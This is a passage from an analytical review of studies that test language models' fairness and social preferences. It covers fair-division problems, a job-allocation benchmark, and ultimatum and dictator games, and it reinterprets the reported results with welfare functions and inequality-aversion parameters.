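People minimised the gap about four times as often as any model did. The models did so only when the allocation was also envy-free or attractive in some other way, according to Hosseini and Khanna. Hosseini and Khanna conclude that the models put efficiency before fairness, but that conclusion relies heavily on Pareto optimality, which many allocations satisfy. Only Llama maximised the total in more than a quarter of its answers.

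In one problem, four goods had to be divided among three recipients. Only one division makes the recipients equal, at (45, 45, 45), and 32.6% of human participants chose it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. The most common answer from both GPT-4o and Claude was (48, 60, 52), which is better for all three recipients. The participants who chose the equal division therefore left everyone worse off than necessary, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found equal numbers. Hosseini and Khanna call the difference between models and people a lack of alignment, but it isn't obvious that a model should copy people here.

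Llama chose (48, 20, 97) in 69% of its replies to the same problem. Compared with (48, 60, 52), this gives one person 40 less and another 45 more. It scores higher under an isoelastic function only if ε is below about 0.18, so if Llama was following such a function, it gave almost no priority to the worse off.

### Money that could have closed the gap

Another problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money. The most natural assignment gives each person one good, for payoffs of 45, 40 and 45. Giving all the money to person 2 then brings everyone to 45. The total is 135, only 5 below the maximum of 140, which requires giving person 1 no goods.

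Among the human participants, 55.1% found the equal solution. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of replies, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama never did. Giving the money to person 3 instead makes the allocation envy-free, because person 3 would otherwise prefer person 1's good. Among people, 12.7% chose this allocation. Gemini chose it in 4% of replies, and the other models never did.

Hosseini and Khanna then wrote more problems in which one allocation was equal, envy-free and had the largest total value. GPT-4o often found that allocation, but the other models rarely did. In one problem where the recipients valued the goods identically, every model except GPT-4o divided the money equally, which left the inequality from the goods in place. This fits the suggestion that even splits in dictator games reflect a norm about dividing money rather than a comparison of payoffs.

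### Choosing from a menu

The results changed sharply when Hosseini and Khanna asked the models to pick the fairest of four or five allocations, mostly those people had proposed most often. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal allocation in more than 60% of replies to each of five problems, and Claude picked it in more than 70% for every problem except the one with money. Gemini picked it in under 2% of replies and Llama in under 1%. Gemini most often picked the allocation with the largest total.

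One of these menus was the lamp, clock and radio problem. GPT-4o and Claude usually chose (35, 35), although the menu also contained (45, 40) and (45, 65), which give both people more. The models had nothing to gain and nobody to punish. No concave welfare function allows this choice, so it is the clearest evidence so far that some models' fair-looking choices don't fit such a function. This evidence depends on the word "fairest", however, which a model may treat as a synonym for "most equal" without judging the equal option best overall.

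A follow-up menu contained no equal allocation. The last four columns give the percentage of replies that chose each option.

| Payoffs | Gap | Total | GPT-4o | Claude | Llama | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 45, 25) | 20 | 115 | 89 | 73 | 4 | 0 |
| (48, 45, 25) | 23 | 118 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (47, 48, 20) | 28 | 115 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| (52, 48, 20) | 32 | 120 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| (92, 45, 20) | 72 | 157 | 0 | 14 | 73 | 93 |

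The top two options differ only in whether one person gets 45 or 48. GPT-4o chose the option with 45 in 89% of replies, which reduced the gap by 3 without giving anyone more. This is the same kind of choice as (400, 400) over (750, 400), except that the chooser isn't one of the recipients.

Gemini's preference for (92, 45, 20) is weaker evidence about its ε, even though it looks extreme. An isoelastic function ranks that option above all the others for any ε below about 2, and values near the top of that range still give substantial priority to the worse off.

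The pattern was weaker in a similar menu that included money. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap in 53% of replies and Claude in 43%, so Hosseini and Khanna's summary that both models minimise inequality in most responses doesn't hold for Claude on this menu. Gemini always chose one of the three options that tied for the largest total, and Llama did so in 85% of replies.

### Inability or preference?

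GPT-4o and Claude pick equal allocations from a menu but hardly ever propose them. The simplest explanation is that they couldn't find them. With three people and four goods, there are 256 possible allocations if the model may leave goods out, and usually only one worthwhile allocation is perfectly equal. Finding the largest total takes no search when values simply add up, because the model can give each good to whoever values it most.

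Hosseini and Khanna tested this by telling the models which objective to pursue. When they asked for a perfectly equal allocation, GPT-4o succeeded in 3% to 37% of replies, depending on the problem. Claude succeeded in at most 12%, Llama in at most 7% and Gemini in at most 2%. When they asked for the largest total, Claude succeeded in 85% to 100% of replies. The other three were less reliable, but still did much better at this than at dividing equally. The models' explanations fit the same account. They often described giving out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, and they contained clear errors, such as wrong comparisons between numbers.

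An unequal proposal from one of these models is therefore poor evidence that it prefers a larger total. But an inability to find the equal allocation does not explain Gemini's and Llama's menu choices, because the menu included that allocation. Those choices may reflect more weight on the total than on equality, or a standard of fairness that gives each good to whoever values it most.

There is some evidence that models default to utilitarian choices when prompts don't ask for fairness. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one, all four models most often returned the allocation with the largest total in the three problems where only one allocation achieved it. But the good-by-good procedure leads to the same answer, so the models may have chosen it as much because it was easy to find as because they preferred it. Asking them to pick the most desirable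 option from a menu would separate the two explanations.

All four models are from 2024. Newer models are much better at small searches of this kind, so inability may explain less of their behavior.

### Thousands of instances, and real ones

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) reports a much larger test of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test used randomly generated problems with two to ten people and up to five goods per person, along with 4,835 real problems from Spliddit.org, a website where people enter how much they value each good and receive a proposed division. The standard prompt asked the models to allocate the goods fairly but did not define fairness.

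The main criterion was envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). An allocation meets it if any envy one person has of another would disappear after removing one good from the envied person's bundle. Unlike full envy-freeness, EF1 is always achievable. The score runs from 0 to 100%, and the worst-treated pair determines it, so an allocation that leaves just one person with nothing they value can score zero.

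| | EF1 score | Proportionality score | Share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 20 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 22 | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 12 | 94 |
| Maximum product | 100 | 81 | 86 |

The last row shows an algorithm that maximises the product of payoffs, which is equivalent to maximising the isoelastic function with ε = 1. Its total falls 14% short of the largest possible, and its allocations always satisfy EF1. The models' totals fell only 6% to 8% short, but the models scored far lower on both fairness measures. If a single ε described their allocations, it would probably be below 1.

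The way Cookson and colleagues generated the problems may have contributed to this. To make fairness conflict with maximising total value, they let some people's values add up to more than others'. In a typical problem with 15 goods, one person's values might sum to 450 and another's to 1,050. A model that gives each good to the person who values it most will then favour people with larger values. The models got better EF1 scores on Spliddit problems, where everyone's values sum to 1,000, than on comparable synthetic problems.

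Cookson and colleagues also varied how they stated the goal. Defining EF1 in the prompt raised the average score, but the score still fell in problems where EF1 and a large total were hard to achieve together. When they posed the task as a combinatorial problem that mentioned neither fairness nor goods, GPT-4o and Gemini no longer showed the same fall, but Claude still favoured a large total.

So GPT-4o and Gemini could satisfy the criterion better than they did when asked to be fair, and inability doesn't fully explain their choices. Their failures to equalise in Hosseini and Khanna's tests are compatible with this, because equalising is harder. Letting people take turns picking their favourite remaining good always produces an EF1 allocation, whereas no comparably simple method produces perfect equality.

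### Twenty models as mayor

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a longer task. The model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns jobs to 12 workers. The workers are smaller language models with anonymous names, and the jobs are mathematics problems and questions that require research. A worker earns a commission for each assignment, whether or not the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the mayor can assign the job to another worker. There are 63 simulations, each with 50 jobs.

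The benchmark measures equality with the Gini coefficient of the number of jobs per worker, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number and close to 1 when one worker gets them all. If k of the 12 workers share the jobs equally and the rest get none, 1 − Gini is k/12. The benchmark measures efficiency as return on investment, which is the number of correct answers divided by computing cost. The final score is 1 − Gini times this return. Shi and colleagues also tested some simple rules for comparison.

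| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest jobs so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (4th) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

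Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation". The models did tolerate inequality. DeepSeek's allocations were about as unequal as dividing the jobs evenly among seven of the twelve workers and giving the other five nothing. GPT-5's were about as unequal as dividing them evenly among five workers and giving the other seven nothing.

But a utilitarian accepts inequality for the sake of a larger total, and the inequality in these models' choices did little to raise the total. The rule that favours the workers with the highest returns so far reached 122, while no model got above 69.46. GPT-5 divided jobs less equally and less productively than DeepSeek. Grok did worse on both measures than the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest jobs. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models.

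Part of the problem seems to be that many models misjudged the workers. The prompt includes a table of each worker's scores on standard tests. Shi and colleagues found that the number of jobs Grok gave each worker correlated at 0.88 with those scores, but only at 0.26 with the worker's actual returns. Allocations by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed the test scores closely, though they tracked returns better than Grok's did. A worker that does well on tests can still be a poor investment if its answers are expensive, and the table in the published prompt doesn't list costs.

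The models may still have been trying to maximise the return and doing it badly. All but Grok achieved clearly more than random choice. Yet when Shi and colleagues made nine of the models give shorter explanations, returns did not reliably improve, judging by detailed results whose column headings appear to be mislabelled. When the explanations were limited to one sentence, eight of the nine distributed jobs more unequally, but returns fell for four of them. Shi and colleagues describe this as becoming more utilitarian, which is hard to accept for a model whose allocations became both less equal and less productive.

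The label has two further problems. First, the mayor is instructed to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and sees both the Gini coefficient and the return after each assignment, so a compromise between them follows the instructions rather than showing a default. Second, the return is not the sum of the workers' payoffs. Workers earn a commission on every assignment, so a utilitarian who counted only their earnings would have no reason to prefer productive workers, and might even prefer workers who fail, because reassigning the job means paying a second commission.

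The final score is best understood as the researchers' own measure, because the prompt doesn't include an instruction to maximise the product of equality and return. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model failed at its own objective. The product also reflects a value judgement that doubling the return makes up for halving 1 − Gini, which is why a rule that concentrates work on about three of the 12 workers scores higher than every model. The score isn't a rank-weighted welfare function, as average payoff times 1 − Gini would be, because the return goes to the town's project and not to the workers. A measure with more weight on equality would change the ranking, though GPT-5 would still come below DeepSeek on any measure that rewards both equality and return.

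### When the model receives a share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used similar goods but gave the model one of the bundles. In a typical question, the model is one of four pirates who divide ten items. It values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket that it values at $73. This share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. The question is whether the share is acceptable or, in other versions, whether the model would like to swap bundles with another pirate.

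The comparison with people is unusually careful because each model answered as 150 separate participants, each paired with a real person who had seen the same ten questions in the same order. The seven models in the main tests included GPT-5.6 Terra, which is much newer than the models in the other fair-division studies. The models' answers matched the paired person's 55% to 67% of the time, and the larger reasoning models matched no better than the small ones. Agreement was highest when the share was clearly too small or very large.

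The models applied stricter standards than people did. They were more likely than people to call envy-free shares fair, but their approval fell steeply when a share met only a weaker criterion, such as EF1. They also approved much less often of the "maximin share", what a person could guarantee by dividing the goods into four bundles and taking the worst. People treated EF1 and maximin shares as about equally fair.

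When asked about swaps, the models were far more likely than people to accept those that benefited both sides. The models almost never accepted a swap that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, which people sometimes did.

Han and colleagues interpret these results as stricter fairness combined with more self-interest. The two are hard to separate, because someone who simply wanted more would also reject a modest share. The swaps are more informative. A model that accepts swaps that benefit both sides and refuses those that would leave it worse off behaves as if only its own bundle mattered, since its own gain is enough to explain the swaps it accepts. These answers therefore can't show how it would divide the same treasure among four strangers.

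### The missing spectator experiment

A standard method in economics for studying third-party choices comes closer to a clean test of the trade-off. A spectator learns how much two workers have earned and decides whether to redistribute the money between them. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used this method with people in the United States and Norway, varying both the source of the inequality and the cost of reducing it. Americans accepted considerably more inequality than Norwegians did. In both countries, people accepted far more inequality when it came from merit rather than luck, while adding a cost of redistribution had a negligible effect. MBA students' choices, however, do respond to the cost.

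No published experiment appears to put a language model in this role with a stated cost of redistribution. Researchers have planned one in which ChatGPT-5 and human spectators receive the same instructions, but it varies merit and luck, not the cost.

Adding a cost to redistribution would be easy. Suppose luck gave one worker $10 and the other $1, and every dollar the poorer worker gains costs the richer one $2. A spectator who cares only about the total would keep the (10, 1) split, as would anyone with an ε below about 0.3. A spectator with ε = 1 would choose (6, 3), and one with ε = 2 would choose roughly (4.97, 3.51). A maximin spectator would choose (4, 4), reducing the total from $11 to $8. One question would give a fairly precise estimate of ε, and the model would only have to compare amounts of money, not search through bundles of goods.

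Repeating the question with earnings that reflect merit would test whether a model's choice depends on how the inequality arose, which none of the fair-division problems can test. The payoffs would be identical, so a welfare function that depends only on payoffs predicts the same choice. Almås and colleagues' participants did not behave that way. A model would resemble them if it redistributed to (6, 3) after a lottery but left (10, 1) alone when the richer worker had done more work, and no value of ε could describe both choices.

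## Do models reject unfair offers at a cost to both sides?

Suppose a proposer keeps $8 of $10 and offers the responder $2. Accepting gives payoffs of (8, 2), and rejecting gives (0, 0). Rejection makes both players worse off, so no welfare function that rises with each person's payoff can rank it above acceptance, however concave the function is. Even a very high ε, which puts nearly all the weight on the worse-off player, favors accepting, because that player is the responder, who gets $2 instead of nothing. Giving the responder's own payoff extra weight strengthens the case for accepting.

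Rejection is the strongest test of a welfare account because it leaves both players with less. An equal split of a fixed sum fits every strictly concave welfare function, and choosing (400, 400) over (750, 375) fits a few of them, but rejecting a $2 offer fits none. Rejecting $2 also costs the responder money, unlike choosing (400, 400) over (750, 400). An offer of zero is a weaker test, because refusing it costs the responder nothing and maximin ranks the two outcomes equally.

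Under the Fehr–Schmidt model, by contrast, rejection can be the better choice, since the lowest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α). Rejecting a share s costs the responder s/(1 − 2s) dollars for each dollar by which it narrows the gap between the two players, and the responder rejects only if α is higher than that cost. The cost is about 13 cents for an offer of 10%, 33 cents for 20%, 75 cents for 30% and $2 for 40%.

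Researchers can also run the formula backwards and calculate α from the lowest share s that a responder accepts:

α = s / (1 − 2s)

Small differences in the threshold imply large differences in α when the threshold is near 50%. A threshold of 45% implies an α of 4.5, and one of 49% implies 24.5.

### Early estimates, and a model that rejected everything

In 2024, Ross and colleagues applied this formula to six models that could correctly calculate both players' payoffs, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Meta's LLaMa 2 13B. They defined each model's threshold as the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time. Five of the six had a lower α than Fehr and Schmidt's human figures, meaning they accepted offers many people would reject.

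LLaMa 2 13B rejected every offer. The formula gave it such a large α that Ross and colleagues left it off their chart. Yet as proposer it offered 56% of the money on average, so it rejected offers as generous as its own. Since no α can explain rejecting an even split, a general tendency to answer "reject" seems a more likely explanation.

The method also overestimates α for models that accept nearly everything. Ross and colleagues used pools of $2 to $10 and allowed only whole-dollar offers. A responder who refuses $0 but accepts $1 therefore has a measured threshold of $1, which implies an α of 1 in a $3 pool and 0.125 in a $10 pool. The true α could be zero in both cases, because the responder loses nothing by refusing $0. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* used similar pools and a similar threshold. This may explain why Gemma got an α of 0.45, which implies rejecting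 anything below about 24% of the pool, despite accepting almost every positive offer.

The estimate of β has a more basic problem. Ross and colleagues calculated it as 1 minus the average share that a model offered, so a proposer who gives away half gets a β of 0.5 and one who gives nothing gets a β of 1. Greater selfishness thus counts as greater "guilt", which makes their finding that models have a higher β than people unreliable.

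### Six models and four sums of money

Araujo and Uhlig avoided the whole-dollar problem by asking directly for the lowest acceptable share. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether each player was a human or an AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a user. The table shows averages over all these settings, and its last column applies the formula to the average threshold.

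| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.23% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

GPT-5 mini's α is 0.0023/(1 − 0.0046), or about 0.002. A responder with that α would pay up to a fifth of a cent to close a dollar of the gap. With Gemma's α of 0.15, the responder would pay up to 15 cents, and with Mistral's α of 7.1, up to about $7. Mistral's α is higher than the 4 that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for the most envious tenth of their population.

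Any concave welfare function predicts GPT-5 mini's near-universal acceptance of offers, but so does pure self-interest. Both also predict GPT-4o's acceptance of $1 out of $100 in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Mistral's result looks like the strongest evidence against a welfare function, but it is weaker than its α suggests. Araujo and Uhlig report that the smallest share Mistral would accept was half, though with considerable variation. They prompted it for a number between 0 and 1, so a habit of answering "half" could produce the same result. The exact α also means little, because near one half a small change in the threshold changes α a lot. If Mistral's average threshold had been 44%, its α would have been 3.7.

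Mistral's own offers don't fit an α of 7.1 either. As a proposer it kept about 38% on average, less than the 47% it demanded as a responder. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, being behind is equally unpleasant in both roles, so a proposer with an α of 7.1 would rather have its offer rejected than keep 38%. Mistral may be averse to a small share only when someone else imposes it, or it may have no stable preference.

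The average for Llama 3.2 3B combines very different results. The model demanded at least half in every pairing except when it played for itself against another AI, where it accepted much less. No finite α is consistent with a demand for half or more, so its implied α of 1.3 doesn't describe any of these pairings well.

The size of the sum also affected some models' choices. Araujo and Uhlig's regression puts Gemma's threshold at about 20% when the sum is $10 and about 3% when it is $10,000. The implied α falls from 0.35 to 0.03, although under the Fehr–Schmidt formula only the shares should matter. In dollars, however, the threshold rises from about $2 to about $300. Gemma answers more like a responder who will give up some money to reject a bad offer, but whose limit grows more slowly than the sum. DeepSeek's distilled model and the small Llama also accepted smaller shares of larger sums,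 whereas GPT-5 mini and Mistral barely changed.

### When rejection pays

A model's stated threshold may differ from how it responds to an actual offer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave twelve open-weight models a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games for each offer. Qwen1.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B rejected nearly every offer, so LLaMa 2 13B is not unique. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer.

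In a second version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so a self-interested responder should refuse any offer below 40. Only a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the group with special training in reasoning, did so reliably. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more.

Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the standard game. When rejection paid 40, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted offers of 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as the model reproducing a memorized human norm, since people often reject offers below about a third. If so, a threshold that resembles the human one may partly reflect memorized results from published experiments, and the α calculated from it would not measure how the model weighs payoffs.

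Qwen3-8B kept accepting, even when this meant taking 10 points instead of 40. Bin Tareaf treats this as a failure to respond to the new incentive, but it could also reflect impartial concern for both players. If the proposer still receives nothing after a rejection, accepting gives the proposer 90 points and the responder 10, while rejecting gives them 0 and 40. Accepting therefore produces both a higher top payoff (90 rather than 40) and a higher bottom payoff (10 rather than 0), so every impartial welfare function that satisfies the Pareto principle favours it.

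Qwen3-8B's other choices fit this interpretation. It always cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and contributed everything in the first and last rounds of the public goods game, which maximises the total in both games. But the model may instead choose whatever sounds most cooperative. A game in which rejection gave both players 60 points would distinguish the two explanations, because rejecting would then produce the larger total.

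Some models destroy payoffs when the task is explicitly about punishment. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models paid to punish unfair divisions more often than people did, and responded less to the cost. Their punishment rates jumped when a 15–15 division became 16–14, but rose little as the division became more unequal. This looks more like a rule against unequal divisions than a dislike that grows with the gap. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 punished unfairness at a high rate whatever the cost, while Qwen 2.5 punished little.

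### Fairness or fear of rejection?

Generous ultimatum offers can be self-interested. Araujo and Uhlig found that many of the models' stated reasons described rejection as the main danger and fairness as a way to avoid it. In one reply, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI responder, to maximize the chance of a payoff above zero.

Offering more than half is bad strategy, since it protects only against responders who reject equal splits. Araujo and Uhlig call offers well above half an "Altruistic Mode" and suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may cause it.

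They also calculate a "forgone payoff" for each offer, which compares the proposer's payoff with the most the proposer could have kept without being rejected. They assume that a human responder accepts 25% or more, and that an AI responder has the model's own average threshold. With a human responder and $10 to divide, the most a proposer can keep is $7.50. A proposer who offers half keeps $5 and so forgoes a third of the $7.50. This isn't a loss of efficiency, because the other $2.50 goes to the responder and the total is still $10.

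The measure can reach 100% whether or not any money is lost. A proposer who gives away the entire $10 forgoes everything, but the other player receives it. A proposer who offers $2 to someone who demands at least $2.50 also forgoes everything, because the offer is rejected and neither side gets any money. Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself against another AI, forwent 96% because it gave away almost all the money. DeepSeek's distilled model forwent 100% when it advised a human playing against an AI. It recommended offering about 10%, less than it would have accepted in the AI's place, so both sides are predicted to get nothing.

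The assumed 25% threshold also makes cautious offers look wasteful. In Fehr and Schmidt's population, a selfish proposer who doesn't know the responder's α does best by offering about a third, so the better chance of acceptance justifies part of the payoff given up by offering more than 25%.

Comparing ultimatum offers with dictator gifts gives a better idea of how much generosity is strategic. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison for ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, whose largest sum equalled about 1,600 hours of local wages. Human responders in that experiment became less likely to reject low offers as the sums grew, much as Gemma's threshold fell in Araujo and Uhlig's results.

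Polachek and colleagues used five sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and collected 3,000 replies per model for the comparison. The table gives the average share each model offered across all five.

| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
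| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(The paper's appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the models that the text calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so the exact versions are uncertain.)

Only the first five models offered more when the other player could reject, and at the largest sum GPT-3.5 Turbo offered less when the other player could reject. Most of Opus's ultimatum offer seems strategic, since it gave almost nothing without the threat of rejection. GPT-5.1 still gave about three-quarters of its ultimatum offer without that threat. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also suggests strategy. In one example, it considers offering one rupee out of 20, notes that people often reject offers below 20%, and chooses five as the safer offer.

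Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models fail to distinguish between the games, but this isn't quite right for GPT-4. Its average offer drops by more than half when the other player gains a veto, so it clearly responds to some difference between the prompts, although a strategic player would raise its offer.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. Both tell the proposer that offering as little as possible leaves them with the most money, a statement Andersen and colleagues had included to produce low offers. The ultimatum prompt adds a longer argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so a model that follows this reasoning might offer less in the ultimatum game. Shorter prompts that differed only in the veto would allow a cleaner comparison.

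Another result of the experiment is hard to reconcile with a concern for equal payoffs. In half of the prompts, the proposer already had 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models offered a smaller share in these prompts, and GPT-4 and Kimi offered about 15 percentage points less. People's offers did not change significantly with prior wealth. A proposer who wanted to equalise total wealth should offer more when they already had money, unless they assumed that the responder had received the same amount.

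### Rejection as deterrence

A model that rejects low offers might still be following a concave welfare function, because rejecting a low offer now may lead to better offers later. The function would then apply to the whole series of games, in which a single rejection need not leave everyone worse off.

Suppose the proposer in a series of $10 games offers $2 until the responder rejects once, then offers $5 in every later game. Over n games, always accepting gives the proposer 8n dollars and the responder 2n. Rejecting the first offer gives each of them 5(n − 1) dollars. A utilitarian would never reject, because rejecting loses $10 and only changes how the players divide later sums. Rejecting scores higher on a function with ε = 1 if there are at least six games, with ε = 2 if there are at least three, and under maximin if there are at least two.

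This reply therefore works for a prioritarian but not for a utilitarian. If it explains the models' rejections, they should be common when proposers can learn from them, and they should lead to higher offers. They should disappear in a round that both players know is the last, or when the prompt says that the players will never meet again and that nobody else will learn of the decision. Araujo and Uhlig's prompts describe a single game but don't rule out later ones, and some of the models' stated reasons mention "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games. Some models may therefore have acted as if more games would follow.

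*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) gives mixed evidence on whether language-model agents reject low offers to get better ones later. In a ten-round experiment with 300 pairs of agents, the rejection rate peaked at 19% in the seventh round and fell to about 2% by the end. Agents who reject for this reason should do so less near the end, when few offers remain to influence, and these agents did, even though the offers were then at their lowest. However, the average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last, so the rejections don't seem to have deterred low offers much. Repeating the experiment with a new proposer in each round, who knows nothing about earlier rejections, would show whether the agents reject to influence later offers.

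Deterrence would cost even less if proposers knew the threshold in advance. A proposer who knows that a model refuses anything below 40% can offer 40%, and then nobody loses any money. Researchers could test whether the threshold serves to deter low offers by telling the model in some prompts that the proposer will see its threshold before making an offer, and in others that the proposer won't. If it does, the threshold should be higher when the proposer will see it. If the threshold stays the same, deterrence is probably not the reason for it.

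### Rejection as a rule for everyone

Another reply is that the model follows a moral rule meant for everyone. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) examined whether this kind of reasoning can explain why people reject offers. In the paper's theoretical model, each player chooses an offer and a rejection threshold before knowing which role they will have. Each player cares about their actual payoff, dislikes receiving less than the other player, with weight α, and considers what they would receive if the other player used the same strategy, with weight κ between 0 and 1.

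Their main result is that κ alone never leads a player to reject a positive offer, except that a player with κ = 1 is indifferent between all thresholds up to half. If everyone copied a player who offers half, everyone would receive half, whether or not they also refused low offers. Refusals can only make this imagined outcome worse, since a player who demands more than they offer would reject their own copy's offer and end up with nothing.

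Rejection requires a positive α, which Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call spite. Moral concern then amplifies it by reducing the weight on the player's actual payoff. If utility is linear in money and the player's own offer is at least as high as their threshold, the lowest acceptable share becomes

s = α / (1 − κ + 2α)

A player with α = 0.5 rejects offers below 25% when κ is 0 and below about 31% when κ is 0.4. A player with α = 0 rejects nothing at any κ below 1. Using estimates from an earlier experiment, the paper predicts that low offers are rejected by some people who give nothing in the dictator game and some who give a lot. In this model, even the second group, which looks more principled, needs some spite to reject anything.

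A defender of the welfare account could reply that this is the wrong rule to universalise. If every responder refused less than 40%, proposers would have to offer 40%, and divisions would become more equal. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model leaves out this benefit because the imagined partner copies the player's offer as well as the threshold. But the benefit comes entirely from changing what proposers do, so this version of the account explains refusal as deterrence across a whole population. It needs evidence that proposers learn what responders generally accept and adjust their offers.

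If a model follows a general rule against unfair offers, its own offers should meet the standard it sets for others. All six of Araujo and Uhlig's models pass this test on average, but DeepSeek's distilled model fails it when it advises a human to offer an AI 10%. A fixed rule should also apply to both large and small sums, which counts against it as an explanation for Gemma's falling threshold. It is also unclear whether a rule for people should apply to a model playing for itself. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that a machine's rejection does not enforce a norm in the way a person's does.

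The most useful test would remove the proposer. Researchers could tell a model that a lottery has given the other player $8 and the model $2, and that it can accept this or leave both with nothing. The model would have no unfair conduct to punish and nobody to deter. When Charness and Rabin gave people a similar choice, nobody destroyed the money. A model that rejects $2 from a proposer but accepts it from a lottery could still have a concave welfare function, along with a policy for how to treat unfair people. If it rejects the $2 in both cases and understands the payoffs, neither punishment nor deterrence can reconcile its choices with such a function.

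## Do the choices survive changes of wording, role and persona?

A welfare function ranks outcomes, so the ranking should stay the same however a prompt describes them. If a model picks (400, 400) over (750, 375) when the prompt frames the choice as sharing, but picks (750, 375) when the prompt frames it as trading, the payoffs alone cannot explain both answers. Any α, β or ε fitted to one prompt would then poorly predict the model's choices under the other.

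Rewording a prompt is a fair test of whether choices are stable only if it leaves the outcomes and the goal unchanged. Calling the recipient a friend may give the chooser a reason to care more about that person, and asking how to make the most money sets a different goal. Researchers have tried both neutral rewordings and substantive changes like these, sometimes in the same prompt.

### The same game in other words

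In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) came closest to changing only the wording. They wrote ten neutral versions of a fixed-sum dictator game and gave each one ten times to eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message).

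Most of the models usually split the sum equally. DeepSeek and Claude hardly departed from 50–50 under any condition, but Gemini's division changed sharply with small changes of wording. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Since these are the same currency, no function of the payoffs can explain the difference. A long system prompt attributed to DeepSeek made several models more generous, while short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually had little effect.

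A welfare function would explain why DeepSeek's and Claude's choices are stable, but so would a habit of answering "half". A game in which the total depends on the players' choices is more informative. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one of them, if the first player defects, the second can also defect, which leaves both with 15, or cooperate, which leaves the second player with 10 and the first with 90.

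GPT-4o appears to have cooperated after a defection every time with the original instructions, but only 2% of the time with a machine-refined version that kept the same payoffs. (The results table labels this measure only x₃, so its meaning is inferred from the structure of the game.) An impartial isoelastic function ranks cooperating, which gives (10, 90), above defecting, which gives (15, 15), only when ε is below about 2.6, so no single ε fits both results. The refined instructions may have made the game clearer, but then the original answers were poor evidence of how GPT-4o weighs payoffs.

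### Advising a player and being one

In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, changing a model's role had the largest effects when the model was asked to play instead of advise. Mistral Small 3.1's average offer rose from 1% to 44%, Mistral Small 3.2's from 6% to 51%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 1% to 45%.

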